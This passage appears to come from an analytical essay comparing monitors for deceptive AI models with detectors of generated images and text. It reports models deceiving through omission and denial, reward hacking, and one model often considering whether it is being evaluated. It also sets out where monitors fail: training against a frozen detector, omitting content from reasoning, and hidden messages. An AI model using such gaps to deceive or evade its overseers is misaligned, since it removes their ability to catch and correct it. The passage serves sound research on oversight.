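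Capability alone doesn't explain how well a model can control its chain of thought, for instance by leaving out specified content when told to. Cheng reported in autumn 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more of this control than any current model. If control depended only on capability, newer models should have overtaken it. How Google trained the model probably matters too, although Cheng's comparison can't show which part of the training is responsible.

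The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that control over the chain of thought was low, rose somewhat with model size and fell with more post-training. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the training recipe, in which case knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning would not be enough to predict much.

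The effect of the training objective probably depends on the model's capability. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, a penalty on that reasoning lowers its reward, and some record is likely to survive. Once it can do the task without written reasoning, it loses nothing by leaving the reasoning out, so even a slight penalty could be enough. The objective would then matter most for tasks that a model can do either way, and the jump from 6 to 40 minutes suggests there are now many more such tasks. But this is an inference from mathematics problems, and planning a deception may need more or less written reasoning.

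### How far the comparison with fakes goes

In both fields, a frozen detector's failure is weak evidence that nothing is left to find. The deceptive GRPO model's replies still had unusual scores, just as text from a model trained to fool Fast-DetectGPT kept a recognisable style. A monitor that played no part in training is a better test, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. That test is still incomplete, since RealGen's images also scored better on a detector that hadn't been used to train it.

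Retraining a monitor differs from retraining an image detector. Real photographs stay the same while a generator learns to imitate them, but a language model's honest and deceptive answers come from the same network. Training against a monitor can therefore change both, and examples collected beforehand may no longer be representative. New examples need labels, which hidden tests can provide for code and background documents can provide for simple lies, but Smith and colleagues see no reliable source of labels for strategic deception.

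Tests may also change the behaviour they are meant to sample. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Answers from those runs may not reliably show what the model would write when it didn't suspect a test.

A monitor may also have less evidence than a detector of generated text, which can pool many messages from the same generator. If a model deceives its developers only once, on an important occasion, the monitor has a single example to judge.

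There are still reasons for optimism. A developer can examine the model's activations, written reasoning and action logs. Smith and colleagues suggest changing details of a prompt to see how the model's behaviour depends on what it seems to believe, which is impossible with a photograph of unknown origin. Perfectly hidden messages require a shared key and an exact match to the cover distribution, and ordinary training rewards neither. In Google's run, most hacks remained visible despite direct pressure, and Anwar and colleagues recovered some of the evidence that their model had lost.

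On a pessimistic reading, a model may only need to leave something out to deceive, which could be harder to detect than a scheme like HUGO, which has to put information into an image and so changes it measurably. The denial in the financial officer's example contains no trace of the log entry, and if the model can decide to write that denial without visible reasoning, the chain of thought contains no trace either. A monitor would then depend on activations, where the evidence under training pressure is limited, or on records of what happened.

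The better reading probably depends on the task. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's researchers still consider monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. They also found that even recent models struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Monitoring is much less useful against a brief false statement, which needs little reasoning and can look exactly like a true one.
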